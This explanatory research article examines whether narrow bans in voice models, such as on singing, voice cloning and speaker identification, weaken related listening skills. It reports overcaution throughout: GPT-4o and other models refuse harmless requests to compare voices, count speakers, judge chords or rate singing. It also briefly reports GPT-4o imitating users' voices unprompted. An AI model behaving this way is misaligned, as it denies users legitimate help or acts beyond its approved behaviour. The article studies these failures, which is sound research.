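# Do narrow safety prohibitions weaken related skills in multimodal models?

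## Bans on singing and mimicry, and the listening skills closest to them

A voice model is an AI system that takes in sound and answers in text or speech. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, uses one for its voice feature. Developers forbid their voice models certain outputs, which may include singing, copying the user's voice, and naming a stranger from a recording. They impose these bans because of copyright, fraud and privacy concerns, not because of how well the model listens.

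Each ban is closely related to a listening skill that nobody means to forbid. Suppose a developer stops a model from singing, and a user then plays it two piano notes and asks which is higher. Answering requires no singing. But a model that can sing in tune must have some internal way of distinguishing notes, and it may use the same mechanism to compare notes it hears. If the ban disrupted that mechanism, the model would get worse at a task no rule covers. Similarly, a ban on copying voices might weaken the model's ability to tell two speakers apart, and a ban on guessing a speaker's character might weaken its ability to hear emotion. A music student, or a language learner who wants help with intonation, would notice the difference.

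Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which researchers train a singing ban into a model and measure how well it hears notes before and after. The available evidence comes from cases that resemble this experiment to varying degrees, depending on how the voice model works and where in the system the ban is applied.

### How a voice model hears and speaks

A computer receives sound as a series of numbers, thousands per second, that record changes in air pressure. In a typical voice model, an audio encoder cuts this series into short slices and turns each slice into a list of numbers that describes how it sounds. A much larger neural network takes in these lists, along with any text, and predicts a reply piece by piece. If the reply is speech, the pieces stand for snippets of sound, and a decoder turns them into an audio signal. The behaviour of all these parts depends on their weights,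 the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The network's representation of something, such as a note or a particular person's voice, is the pattern of internal activity that encodes it.

Pitch is how high or low a sound seems to a listener, and it rises with the rate of vibration. The A above middle C vibrates 440 times a second, and the A an octave higher vibrates 880 times. Western tuning divides the octave into twelve equal steps, each of which raises the rate by about 5.9%, so the next note above the first A vibrates about 466 times a second. A two-note test can range from easy (an octave apart) to hard (one step or less), and a model that guesses will be right half the time. Prosody is the melody, stress, rhythm and pace of speech. It distinguishes the statement "You're leaving." from the question "You're leaving?" and conveys much of what people hear as boredom or anger.

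Older voice products used separate models for hearing and speaking. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the original ChatGPT Voice used one model to transcribe the user's speech, a second to write a reply, and a third to read it aloud. A singing ban could damage the speaking model without changing the transcription model, because the two have separate weights. Transcription would also have removed most of the pitch information before the text reached the language model. GPT-4o, which OpenAI brought to ChatGPT's voice feature in 2024, processes all inputs and outputs with the same neural network, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Because one network does both jobs, a change to how it speaks can in principle affect how it hears.

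### Where a ban can sit

The simplest ban is an instruction, such as "do not sing," that the developer places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. The model processes it like any other text, and its weights do not change.

An output filter is a separate program that checks what the model produces and blocks whatever breaks the rule. It, too, leaves the model's weights unchanged. A filter that detects music may cut off a model that hums the higher of two notes, but a spoken answer such as "the second one" contains no music for it to detect.

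Developers can also build the ban into the model by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. To teach refusal, they pair forbidden requests with replies that decline them and adjust the weights until the model declines such requests by itself. They usually mix in permitted requests with ordinary answers so that the model learns to tell the two apart. Alternatively, they can train the model only on permitted kinds of output until it rarely produces any other kind. Both methods are meant to change how the model handles requests, but they could also affect other abilities because the adjusted weights may serve other purposes.

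Unlearning goes further, using training or editing meant to remove a chosen piece of knowledge or ability from a model, so that a request for a song would fail even if the model didn't refuse it. The developer intends that loss, and the open question is how much else depends on what is removed.

Only fine-tuning and unlearning change a model's weights, so only they can destroy a skill. An instruction or a filter can keep a good answer from reaching the user, but removing it leaves exactly the same model as before. Anyone who suspects that a ban has harmed a model's hearing should first find out how the ban was imposed.

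### The safeguards in GPT-4o

OpenAI combined several kinds of safeguards in GPT-4o, which it divides into post-training (the training that follows a model's long initial phase) and classifiers in the finished product (programs that sort outputs into allowed and forbidden). The table groups the five safeguards most relevant to listening.

| What OpenAI restricted | Measures | Type | Change to the weights |
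|---|---|---|---|
| Singing | An order not to sing; blocks on music | Instruction, output filter | None |
| Copyrighted audio | Training to decline; text filters adapted to audio | Trained refusal, filter | Yes, from the training |
| Unapproved voices | Training on approved voices; a check on the voice in use | Training on permitted output, output filter | Yes, from the training |
| Naming a speaker by voice | Training to decline | Trained refusal | Yes |
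| Inferences about a speaker | Training to decline or to hedge | Trained refusal, trained hedging | Yes |

For the limited alpha of Advanced Voice Mode, an early trial release of the voice feature, OpenAI told the model "to not sing at all" and built filters to detect and block outputs that contained music. It did not use unlearning, and the singing ban is the only prohibition covered here that left the model's weights unchanged, so it is a less obvious test case than it first appears. OpenAI listed both measures under copyrighted content, so its concern was with songs that somebody owns.

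According to the same entry, OpenAI also trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for copyrighted material, including audio. OpenAI does not describe the training examples, but they may well have included requests to perform well-known songs. Even so, the training concerned ownership, and a model can learn to refuse to sing a famous ballad without any change in how it encodes a melody. If GPT-4o were poor at comparing notes, the line of text and external filter used to ban singing could not have been the cause, because neither alters the network. The copyright training could have altered it, but that is a much less direct explanation. The early singing ban is therefore a weaker example of weight damage than it looks.

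To control which voice GPT-4o used, OpenAI trained the model's sound output directly. It put a sample of an approved voice in the system message, the block of instructions that opens a conversation, and used that voice for the ideal replies in all audio post-training. A separate classifier checked GPT-4o's speech as it was produced and blocked the output if the speaker did not match the chosen voice. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice. About one in 25 of its alarms was false in English and one in 20 in other languages, where OpenAI acknowledged that it cut off more conversations than necessary.

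During testing, OpenAI saw rare cases in which GPT-4o began imitating the user's voice without being asked. It described this as a continuing weakness of the model that the classifier kept in check. The training on approved voices had therefore not removed the ability to mimic. This is evidence against the most drastic kind of spillover (a change in a permitted skill caused by a ban), because a network that can reproduce a stranger's voice from a conversation must still encode much of what makes that voice distinctive. These cases do not rule out a smaller loss of precision.

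OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify speakers from their voices, but the model may still use what is said. It should name Abraham Lincoln if someone recites "four score and seven years ago", because the words identify the source of the quotation, but decline to identify a celebrity reading a random sentence. It may also name a speaker whom the recording explicitly identifies. The closest skills are those that use the voice without naming anyone, such as telling whether two clips come from the same person. OpenAI's published figures concern the refusals, and show that the share of correct ones rose from 0.83 in an early version to 0.98 in the released model.

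OpenAI split inferences about speakers into two groups. It trained GPT-4o to refuse "ungrounded inference", which means conclusions that audio alone could not support, such as a speaker's intelligence, religion, occupation or criminal history. The other group covers sensitive traits that a listener could plausibly judge from audio, such as accent and nationality. For these, the model should give a hedged answer, such as "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British ..." This policy keeps the listening skill in use, because the model cannot answer without recognizing the accent. Emotion is not among the examples for either group, so asking whether a speaker sounds upset is close to what the model was trained to refuse but not clearly covered by it.

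OpenAI also used a classifier on written transcripts of the conversation to block violent, erotic and otherwise disallowed speech. Transcripts don't record pitch or prosody, so those filters have little to do with either.

### GPT-Live and its successor

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o's generation of voice technology in ChatGPT with GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time. GPT-Live still does both in one network, which OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes as "a single model that reasons over incoming and outgoing audio together". Speaking and hearing could therefore still interfere with each other in the current design.

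If anything, the new design depends more on listening. Earlier systems used a small extra model, a turn detector, to guess when the user had finished. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes how OpenAI removed that detector from the audio path. GPT-Live itself now decides, many times a second, whether to speak or keep waiting. People judge this partly from prosody, because speakers tend to slow down and lower their pitch when they are about to stop. If GPT-Live uses the same cues, serious damage to its perception of prosody should cause badly timed interruptions. OpenAI tests for those, but damage to the model's perception of musical notes could go unnoticed.

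GPT-Live speaks in a set of predefined voices. OpenAI mentions safeguards against imitating real people but does not specify whether they are filters, training or both. Businesses must apply for a custom voice, so part of the restriction is a limit on access that does not affect the model's weights.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that the model was already "policy-compliant by default" on voice cloning and impersonation, which suggests that developers may not always have to impose such bans on a model. Red teamers inside and outside the company tried to provoke bad behaviour, starting before the model had received any safety training and with the surrounding filters switched off. They tested impersonation, speaker identification, childlike voices, self-harm, scams and several other areas. OpenAI then concentrated on the problems they found, such as sexual content and emotional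 reliance, rather than on voice cloning or impersonation.

If a model does not clone voices to begin with, its developer has less reason to train it to refuse, and a refusal that was never trained cannot affect other skills. But the phrase does not explain why the model complied. GPT-Live may have been unable to imitate a voice on request, or it may have been able to but kept to the voice it had. Ordinary training on a fixed set of voices could produce the second result, much as GPT-4o's approved voices served as its ideal replies. That training would still change the weights in a way that discourages mimicry, even if nobody counted it as safety training.

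The safety tests in the card would not reveal the effects of a ban on singing. They use recordings from consenting users and synthetic speech to check whether the model's replies are safe in areas such as self-harm and sexual content. They do not test whether the model recognizes pitch or prosody correctly, and the card does not mention singing.

By the end of October 2026, ChatGPT's Live option ran on a successor, GPT-Live-1.1, and a variant, GPT-Live-1.1 Quip. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, lists nine general voices and fifteen others, nearly all of them for languages other than English. It has no rule on singing. The 2024 order applied to an early trial of an older model, so it does not describe the current product.

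### Hidden, lost and never acquired

A model with a singing ban might do badly on the two-note question for any of three reasons. The skill may be hidden, meaning that the model still has it but does not show it, for instance because it treats any question about notes as a request to perform and declines. In that case, changing the wording or removing an instruction may bring back the right answers. The skill may be lost, meaning that the model did well before the ban but now does poorly even when it does not decline and is tested under the most favourable conditions possible. Or the model may never have acquired the skill. Current voice models are poor enough at identifying pitch that this last explanation is worth checking before blaming a ban.

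Some systems could not have acquired the skill. ChatGPT still offers an option named Standard, which transcribes speech before the language model generates a reply, so a failure in that mode is not evidence about the effects of bans. Developers can also prevent a skill from forming by leaving material out of the initial training, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o with images whose owners had opted out. If a developer left out all music, the model might neither sing nor hear notes well, even without a later ban.

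A raw score may not distinguish these explanations. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 note pairs right before a ban. Afterwards it declines 40 and gets 54 of the other 60 right. Its score has dropped to 54 per cent, hardly better than guessing, but it was still right on 90 per cent of the pairs it answered. Unless it happened to decline the hardest pairs, it can hear the differences as well as before, and its score fell because it refused to answer. If it had answered all 100 pairs and scored 54, the skill would look lost. If it had also scored 54 before the ban, there would have been almost no skill for the ban to damage. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs a separate count of refusals and a copy of the model from before the ban. With a closed model such as GPT-4o, only the developer has that copy.

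## How a trained refusal spreads to harmless requests

To train a refusal, a developer fine-tunes the model on a mix of refusals and ordinary answers. For each example, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the given reply more probable. After thousands of these adjustments, the model also declines requests that resemble the ones refused in the examples. It learns the boundary between what to refuse and what to answer (the refusal boundary) from the examples, not from a written rule. Where the examples leave a gap, the boundary can fall in the wrong place.

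A small share of refusals in the training data can change how a model responds to both harmful and harmless requests. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three text models on 20,000 ordinary exchanges and only 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful test requests, but the refusal rate for harmless requests that looked harmful rose above 20%. An example is how to "kill a python process", which means stopping a computer program. During the early and middle parts of training, the smallest model had roughly a 10% probability of refusing even a request as plain as describing how a hurricane forms.

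Lu and colleagues attribute this over-refusal to the way training on one request changes the model's reply to another. They count two requests as similar if the weight changes that would alter the model's reply to one would also alter its reply to the other. When training makes the model more likely to refuse one request, it also makes the model more likely to refuse the other, roughly in proportion to their similarity. Harmful requests and harmless requests that look harmful were already very similar by this measure when fine-tuning began, and they stayed similar throughout.

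The same reasoning applies to a singing ban. Suppose a user plays a recording of a song and makes one of three requests: "sing this song", "is this singer flat?" or "what note is this?" The requests share words, sounds or both, but only the first breaks the rule. Suppose the model initially has a 1% chance of refusing each request, and training multiplies the odds of refusing the banned one by 10,000. If the effect on the logarithm of the odds is proportional to a request's similarity to the banned one, training multiplies the odds of refusing a request half as similar by the square root of 10,000, which is 100. The similarities in the table are invented.

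| Request | Similarity to the banned request | Odds of refusal multiplied by | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sing this song" | 1 | 10,000 | 99% |
| "Is this singer flat?" | 0.5 | 100 | 50% |
| "What note is this?" | 0.25 | 10 | 9% |
| "What is the capital of France?" | 0 | 1 | 1% |

Each training example here is correct, but nothing in the training brings refusals in the middle two rows back down. In a voice model, the sound itself can also become a cue to refuse. If every training example with music ends in a refusal, the model can fit all of them by refusing whenever it detects music.

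### Training on permitted near-misses

The obvious remedy is to add to the training data requests that come close to the ban without breaking it, together with proper answers. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) tested this on a ban that, like a singing ban, forbids one activity within a larger subject. The text model, Qwen3-8B, was supposed to refuse to write propaganda or targeted political persuasion but still answer factual questions about the same election.

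The model was first trained on refusals alone, which raised its refusal rate on the banned political requests from 9.47% to 84.75%. But it also refused 74% of the safe requests in XSTest, a general set of 250 harmless questions with alarming wording or subjects, up from 2% before training. Its rate of unsafe answers on three broader tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, which on its own would make the training look like a great success.

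López-Ávila and colleagues built 1,539 pairs of test requests, each with one request to refuse and one to answer on the same topic. Without near-misses in training (permitted requests that resemble banned ones), the model wrongly refused 32.94% of the permitted requests. Adding about 5,000 near-misses reduced that to 4.16%, but correct refusals also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. That is about 443 fewer wrong refusals and 64 more banned requests that the model did not refuse. A developer who bans singing could accept that trade more easily than one guarding against weapons advice, who might reject it.

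For a singing ban, the pairs should use the same recording, with a refusal after "sing this song" and an answer after "is this singer flat?" The music then appears equally often with refusals and with answers, so the model cannot use it as a cue to refuse. The source of the permitted answers may also matter. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers from an outside source with checked answers from the model itself, refusals of the safe XSTest requests fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, but they tested only one subject and mostly one model.

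Lu and colleagues had less success with near-misses, which are harmless requests that look harmful. They added near-misses from XSTest to the fine-tuning data and tested the models on a different collection, OR-Bench. This raised the share of OR-Bench requests that one model answered from 34% to 53%, but another model stayed at 59%. A likely reason is that XSTest has only a few hundred general near-misses, whereas López-Ávila and colleagues wrote thousands for the particular ban they were training.

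Lu and colleagues did better by adding a stage before the refusal training, in which they adjusted the weights to push the model's representations of harmful requests further from those of harmless requests that look harmful. The two models then answered 71% and 85% of the OR-Bench requests. However, several scores on knowledge tests fell, one of them from 45% to 39%. This would be a concern for a voice model because the main thing "sing this song" and "what note is this?" have in common is the melody, and training that separates the two requests could disturb how the model represents it. A remedy for over-refusal could therefore cause some of the damage to the model's hearing that people might blame on the ban.

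Near-misses have also helped in models that accept speech. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, trained three generations of Alibaba's Qwen audio models to refuse harmful spoken questions. In one version of the training data, each harmful question was paired with a harmless near-miss. For example, a question about teaching a dog to kill cats was paired with one about teaching it to befriend them. In another version, the harmless questions were unrelated to the harmful ones. The near-misses reduced wrong refusals by an average of 6.19% with similar safety. Another method directly moved the models' representations of harmful questions towards refusal and those of harmless questions away from it. This left wrong refusals only 0.88% above their level before any of this training.

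Yang, Qu and colleagues froze the audio encoder's weights in all these runs, so the refusal training cannot have damaged the encoder. It could still have affected how the language model used the encoder's output. A developer who wants to ban singing at low risk to the model's hearing could also freeze the encoder, provided the unwanted behaviour can be trained away without changing it.

The wording of the refusals also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates a typical refusal into a statement that declines the request and an explanation, and identifies the statement as a cause of false refusals. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and rarely made the model less safe. This makes sense because "I can't help with that" fits any request, while "performing this song could infringe its copyright" is an odd reply to a question about a musical note.

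The order of training can also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models that learned both to refuse harmful requests and to decline questions they could not answer reliably. General ability and factual accuracy dropped substantially when the safety training came first, but not when it came second. The researchers suggest that putting safety training first broadly suppressed the models' answers. If so, at least part of the drop came from models withholding knowledge they still had, and a similar drop on a music test would need to be checked for the same effect.

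### The refusal direction

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity for signs that it is about to refuse a request. At any point in the model's processing, this activity is a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers record the list before the model responds, for many requests it refuses and many it answers. They then average the lists in each group and subtract the average for answered requests from the average for refused ones, number by number. The resulting list of differences is the refusal direction. Researchers often group requests by whether the model should refuse them, not whether it does, so the direction may also reflect differences in subject or phrasing.

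Early work described one such direction for all refusals. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed eleven, covering reasons for refusing that ranged from hate speech to incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Pairs of these directions typically had a similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet artificially strengthening any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

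A singing ban might therefore have its own direction and still make the model more reluctant in general. However, Joad and colleagues intervened on models that were already trained, and the results with near-misses show that training can be more selective.

*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) examines where in a voice model the refusal direction matters. Developers usually build such models by attaching audio parts to a language model that has already learned to refuse harmful text. Foo and Lee gave five voice models harmful spoken requests and harmless ones on the same subjects. The models' tendency to refuse depended mostly on the middle and later stages of the language model, and hardly at all on the directions Foo and Lee tested at the point where audio enters it. In the model they studied most closely, a direction computed from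 written requests had almost the same influence on spoken requests as one computed from speech.

This suggests that these voice models largely inherit their refusals from text, and that a refusal can arise after the audio encoder has processed the input. A model that refuses to name a note may still have processed the note correctly. But Foo and Lee used synthetic voices reading text aloud, so all the harmful content was in the words. A ban triggered by music or by the sound of a voice could depend more on the model's audio components. Their experiments also show where in the model the tendency to refuse depends on this direction, but the computation that determines whether to refuse may happen elsewhere.

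*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) provides more direct evidence that a model can refuse a request it has classified correctly. Zhao, Huang and colleagues recorded the internal activity of text models at the last word of the user's request and again at the end of the whole prompt, after some formatting symbols. When a model went on to refuse a harmless request, its activity at the last word resembled its activity for other harmless requests, but by the end of the prompt it resembled its activity for other refused requests.

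To check that harmfulness and refusal were distinct, Zhao and colleagues followed each harmless request with a question about whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the model's activity along a direction associated with harmfulness changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction might have a shallower effect, making the model produce words typical of refusals.

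A model asked a music question could therefore recognize the request as permitted, encode the note accurately, and still decline. That would be a hidden skill in the strict sense. Zhao and colleagues looked for harmfulness inside the models, not pitch, so their experiments do not show that this happens with notes. But the results do show that a refusal is poor evidence of what a model represents internally.

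### Over-refusal in voice models

*AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, June 2026) is the largest test of harmless spoken requests. It combines speech that sounds harmful with background audio that makes it innocent, such as the sounds of a game, a show or an emergency response. It has 50 background scenes with ten spoken requests each, and varies the speaker's gender, emotion and speed to produce 3,000 recordings. Four language models screened the requests. People then checked a tenth of the 500 combinations of scene and request, and judged 92% of the speech harmful by itself but 95.3% of the full recordings harmless.

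All twelve voice models refused some of these harmless recordings, at an average rate of about 37%. Rates ranged from 17.8% for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. OpenAI's GPT-Audio refused 42.8%, and its smaller version 20.2%. Models that refused more harmless recordings were not necessarily safer. The benchmark's combined score implies that Qwen2-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each refused about 83% of the harmful-sounding speech when it came without the background, although Gemini refused nearly four times as many of the harmless recordings.

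Every model refused less often, on average, when it also received a written description of the background. So these refusals came at least partly from failures to interpret the audio or to use the information in it. A model that already has trouble interpreting sound may refuse more because it misses the evidence that a request is harmless, which is the reverse of the usual concern that bans weaken skills. For the same reason, a voice model could wrongly refuse to identify a tune that a user hums if it cannot distinguish that request from a request for a duet.

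Instructions also strongly affected refusal rates. A prompt that stressed safety raised them to as high as 100% in some cases. A prompt that asked the model to consider the background and the speaker's intent before deciding lowered them, from 43% to 18% for GPT-Audio and from about 31% to 5% for Gemini 3 Flash. The weights were identical in each comparison, so the models already had the ability to answer many of the requests they had refused.

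The speaker's voice had a smaller, inconsistent effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused more happy-sounding requests than neutral ones (68.5% versus 65.8%), while Qwen3-Omni refused fewer (44.5% versus 49.8%). Faster speech led to more refusals from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but fewer from MiMo-V2-Omni. The largest reported differences were between male and female voices, with Qwen3-Omni refusing 49.8% of requests in male voices and 41.8% in female voices. The researchers suggest that these details may have little influence because current models perceive them poorly. A weak effect of emotion on refusals therefore cannot show that a model recognizes emotion well and sensibly ignores it.

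### Strengthening refusals without retraining

Developers can also make a model refuse more without changing its weights, but this too can lead it to refuse harmless requests. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) first tested two defensive prompts on Qwen2-Audio, using pairs of harmful and harmless spoken questions, such as how to make a fake bank statement and how to obtain an official one. Without a defence, the model refused 62% of the harmful questions and 21.6% of the harmless ones. One prompt raised these figures to 75.6% and 36%, and the other to 90% and 63.6%.

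With the two prompts, Qwen2-Audio's average score on AirBench, a general test of audio understanding scored from 1 to 10, fell only slightly, from 7.43 to 7.39 and 7.31. Most AirBench questions are far from anything forbidden, so a developer could make a model much worse at answering harmless questions that resemble forbidden ones without noticing it in the average. The same prompts lowered Kimi-Audio's score on music questions from 7.07 to 6.62 and 6.66. A prompt cannot change a model's weights, so this is a small example of a safety measure that worsens answers about music without any loss of the underlying skill.

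SARSteer, the researchers' own method, is designed to strengthen refusals more selectively, pushing the model to refuse harmful requests without changing how it handles harmless ones. It first measures how the model's internal activity shifts when a sentence such as "I cannot assist with that" accompanies harmful spoken requests. It then removes from that shift anything it shares with the main patterns of activity on 100 harmless requests. Finally, it adds a scaled-down version of the remainder to the model's activity as the model replies.

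Lin and colleagues report the result as a balanced score, the average of the share of harmful questions refused and the share of harmless questions not refused. It rose from 70.2% to 79.95% for Qwen2-Audio and from 61.4% to 88.8% for Kimi-Audio. Refusing more harmful questions also raises the score, so the improvement does not necessarily mean fewer wrong refusals. Under SARSteer, Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to only 10.8% of the harmful questions, so it probably refused around 90% of them. If so, it refused about 30% of the harmless questions, which is far better than with the stricter prompt but worse than with no defence. Kimi-Audio's score is more encouraging, because it means the model refused at most 22.4% of the harmless questions.

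SARSteer left Qwen2-Audio's AirBench music score unchanged at 7.36 and lowered Kimi-Audio's from 7.07 to 6.89. AirBench's music questions cover music broadly, so these scores are only a rough guide to how well the models distinguish notes.

### Refusals to judge a speaker's age

A model can refuse a listening task almost every time. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, played recordings of children under 13 to several models and asked whether the speaker was over 13, whether they were over 18, and how old they were. OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview refused the over-13 question 94% of the time on short scripted clips from 28 children, but it almost never refused on recordings of older children talking in class.

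When the model answered about the longer classroom recordings, it wrongly judged the children to be over 13 2.5% of the time. GPT-4o made that mistake more than half the time when it had only transcripts of the same speech. The sound evidently helped, so the model may have had some ability to judge age even on the scripted clips where it refused. However, the two sets differed in the children's ages and the kind of speech, so success on one does not guarantee success on the other.

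In May 2026, OpenAI retired that model and replaced it with gpt-audio. The new model was asked two yes-or-no questions about the scripted and other short clips, 924 times each, and refused every time. When asked for an age, it sometimes responded, but only to say that it was ready to help and needed the recording. OpenAI may have intended the model to decline questions about age, in which case the ban had not spread. Stewart and colleagues also could not rule out that the audio never reached the model.

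Their caution was justified, because a software fault had distorted their first round of tests. The software that sent the recordings had encoded them twice, which made them unreadable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash described young children as having mature adult voices and refused to estimate an age for 16.7% of the clips. After an update fixed the fault, those refusals disappeared, and the model's estimate for one seven-year-old dropped from 48 to 7.

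## What GPT-4o refused and what it could still hear

GPT-4o is an old model, and OpenAI has retired the audio version it offered to outside developers. Before that, researchers tested it on an unusually wide range of listening tasks, some of which OpenAI had banned and some of which were unrelated to any ban. They recorded its refusals as well as its wrong answers.

Most of this evidence comes from *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study from National Taiwan University. The study tested gpt-4o-audio-preview-2024-10-01, which developers accessed through OpenAI's API, not ChatGPT. OpenAI's instruction not to sing was for ChatGPT's early voice trial, so it probably didn't affect the results. The refusals OpenAI had trained into the model would still have applied, and Lin and colleagues did not try to get around them.

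### The benchmarks and the refusal counts

The study used three benchmarks. *Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the largest, has 180 tasks collected from researchers around the world, covering speech, music and other sounds. A typical task combines a written instruction with one or more recordings. MMAU has 10,000 multiple-choice questions that require expert knowledge or reasoning about sound. CMM tests whether a model reports sounds that are not there, and the study used 400 of its questions.

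Lin and colleagues compared GPT-4o with random guessing and with the published scores of other systems. On Dynamic-SUPERB, these systems were eight voice or music models, such as Qwen2-Audio, and Whisper-LLaMA, which transcribes a recording and passes the text to a language model. Whisper-LLaMA's scores give an idea of how well a model can do from the words alone.

A refusal counts as a wrong answer on Dynamic-SUPERB's classification tasks, so Lin and colleagues also counted refusals separately, in two ways. They searched the replies for words such as "sorry" and "apologize", and asked a small language model whether each reply was a refusal.

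Both methods miscounted refusals. The language model counted many ordinary transcripts and translations as refusals. It also received only text, so it could mistake an audio response for a refusal. The word search missed refusals that didn't include an apology. On two tasks about singing, for example, GPT-4o sometimes wrote out the lyrics instead of following the instruction. Lin and colleagues inspected replies by hand to decide which method's count to trust for each task.

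How missing answers are counted can affect a score more than the answers themselves. When Stewart and colleagues played GPT-4o six-second clips of children under 13, it wrongly judged the speaker to be over 13 in 42.5% of its valid answers. That error rate falls to 14.7% if every missing answer is counted as correct and rises to 80.1% if every one is counted as an error. Technical limits caused many of the missing answers in that test, but refusals would distort a score in the same way.

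### Requests close to the bans

GPT-4o refused every request to turn a musical score into singing. It also refused to rate the quality of other people's singing, which requires only listening. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model treated the rating as an unfounded judgement about the singer, a kind of inference OpenAI had trained it to decline. GPT-4o also often refused to split overlapping speakers into separate recordings, perhaps because this meant producing voices other than its approved ones.

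GPT-4o refused nearly all requests to judge a speaker's age or gender. OpenAI's examples of inferences the model should refuse to make include gender identity but not age, so the age refusals may have been intended or a side effect.

Other researchers did get answers to such questions. According to *Hearing Health in Home Healthcare* (2025), GPT-4o's audio model identified speakers' gender correctly 86% of the time, and its age categories largely matched their true ages. Qwen2-Audio was right about gender 81% of the time. The recordings and instructions differed from those in the Taiwan study, and the version of GPT-4o may have too. Still, these results show that GPT-4o could recognize both traits, so it probably still had that ability when it refused to answer in the Taiwan study.

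GPT-4o also refused requests that reveal nothing personal about anyone. It often declined to count the speakers in a recording, for instance. *HalluAudio* (2026), a benchmark of false answers about audio, includes a clearer example. The question was what the female in a recording says, and the correct answer was that no female is speaking. GPT-4o replied that it could not help with "identifying specific speakers from audio recordings", though nobody had asked it to identify anyone. The ban on naming speakers seems to have spread to a question that uses some of the same words, but this is a single case, and five other models also failed to answer.

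Difficulty does not explain the age refusals well. GPT-4o almost always refused the over-13 question on Stewart and colleagues' scripted clips of speakers aged 5 to 10. On the same clips, it refused to estimate the speaker's age in 81% of attempts and to say whether the speaker was over 18 in 96.4%. Telling that a seven-year-old is not an adult is surely easier than naming the child's age, yet GPT-4o refused the easier question more often. Mentioning a legal threshold may have made the question seem more sensitive.

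### Telling two voices apart

Dynamic-SUPERB includes two tasks in which a model must judge whether two clips come from the same person. The tasks are nearly identical but use different recordings and instructions. GPT-4o tended to refuse one and answer the other. Lin and colleagues suspect that the wording of the instructions explains the difference, or possibly the audio quality. On the task GPT-4o tended to answer, the nine comparison systems were right between 44% and 51% of the time, which is about chance. If GPT-4o simply refused tasks that are hard for voice models, it should have refused this one too.

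A later test suggests that the task may have been easy for GPT-4o. *SEA-SpeechBench* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 11 languages used in Southeast Asia and included 7,827 comparisons between pairs of clips. With English instructions, GPT-4o scored 14.49 out of 100, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 58.01. But GPT-4o had refused 89.5% of the questions and answered all the others correctly. If those percentages cover the whole set, it gave about 820 answers, and getting them all right by guessing is practically impossible.

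This is the clearest evidence of a hidden skill in GPT-4o. Its score would normally suggest that it could not distinguish voices, but all of its failures were refusals. It was right every time it answered, though it may have answered mainly when the two voices were obviously different, such as a man's and a woman's. It could have made many mistakes on closer pairs among the 89.5% it refused.

A model that refuses often may also be bad at the task. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an Alibaba model, scored 15.55 on the same task and also refused often, but it made many mistakes when it answered. Liao and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's refusals to a privacy policy against identifying speakers. That explanation fits GPT-4o's accuracy, but they did not test it.

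He, Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* that GPT-4o, which was trained not to name speakers, could still identify some public figures by voice when it did not refuse. The training had therefore not removed the underlying ability, so it probably did not destroy the ability to compare voices either.

### Questions about music and faked audio

GPT-4o also refused many questions about music, although none asked it to sing or reproduce a song. The table compares its behaviour with the best score among the nine other systems. In the tonic task, the model had to identify the tonic, or home note of a scale, from strokes on a South Indian drum.

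| Task | GPT-4o's response | Best comparison system |
|---|---|---|
| Major or minor chord | High refusal rate | 51% |
| Tonic of a drum | High refusal rate | 13% |
| Sequence of pitches in a song | High refusal rate | Error rate of 100% |
| Pitch of an instrument's note | Usually answered | 18% |
| Timing of beats (MARBLE version) | Refused | No usable answers |
| Genre (HEAR version) | High refusal rate | 44% |
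| Genre (MARBLE version) | Higher score than all nine | 3% |
| Genre (FMA version) | Higher score than all nine | 16% |

The chord task has only two possible answers, so the best comparison system, at 51%, did no better than guessing. Every system also struggled with the drum task and with naming the key of a piece of music, another task in the same group. On the key task, Qwen2-Audio was right 17% of the time and none of the other eight systems exceeded 3%. Given these results, we should not assume that GPT-4o's refusals hid an excellent sense of pitch.

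GPT-4o also mostly refused the tests for faked audio. It scored 1.57% on detecting machine-generated music and speech, 0% on detecting altered background noise, and 0% on detecting machine-generated singing. All three tasks have two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. Detecting fakes is closely related to copying voices, because both depend on fine details of how a voice sounds, but we can learn almost nothing from these scores about whether GPT-4o could hear those details.

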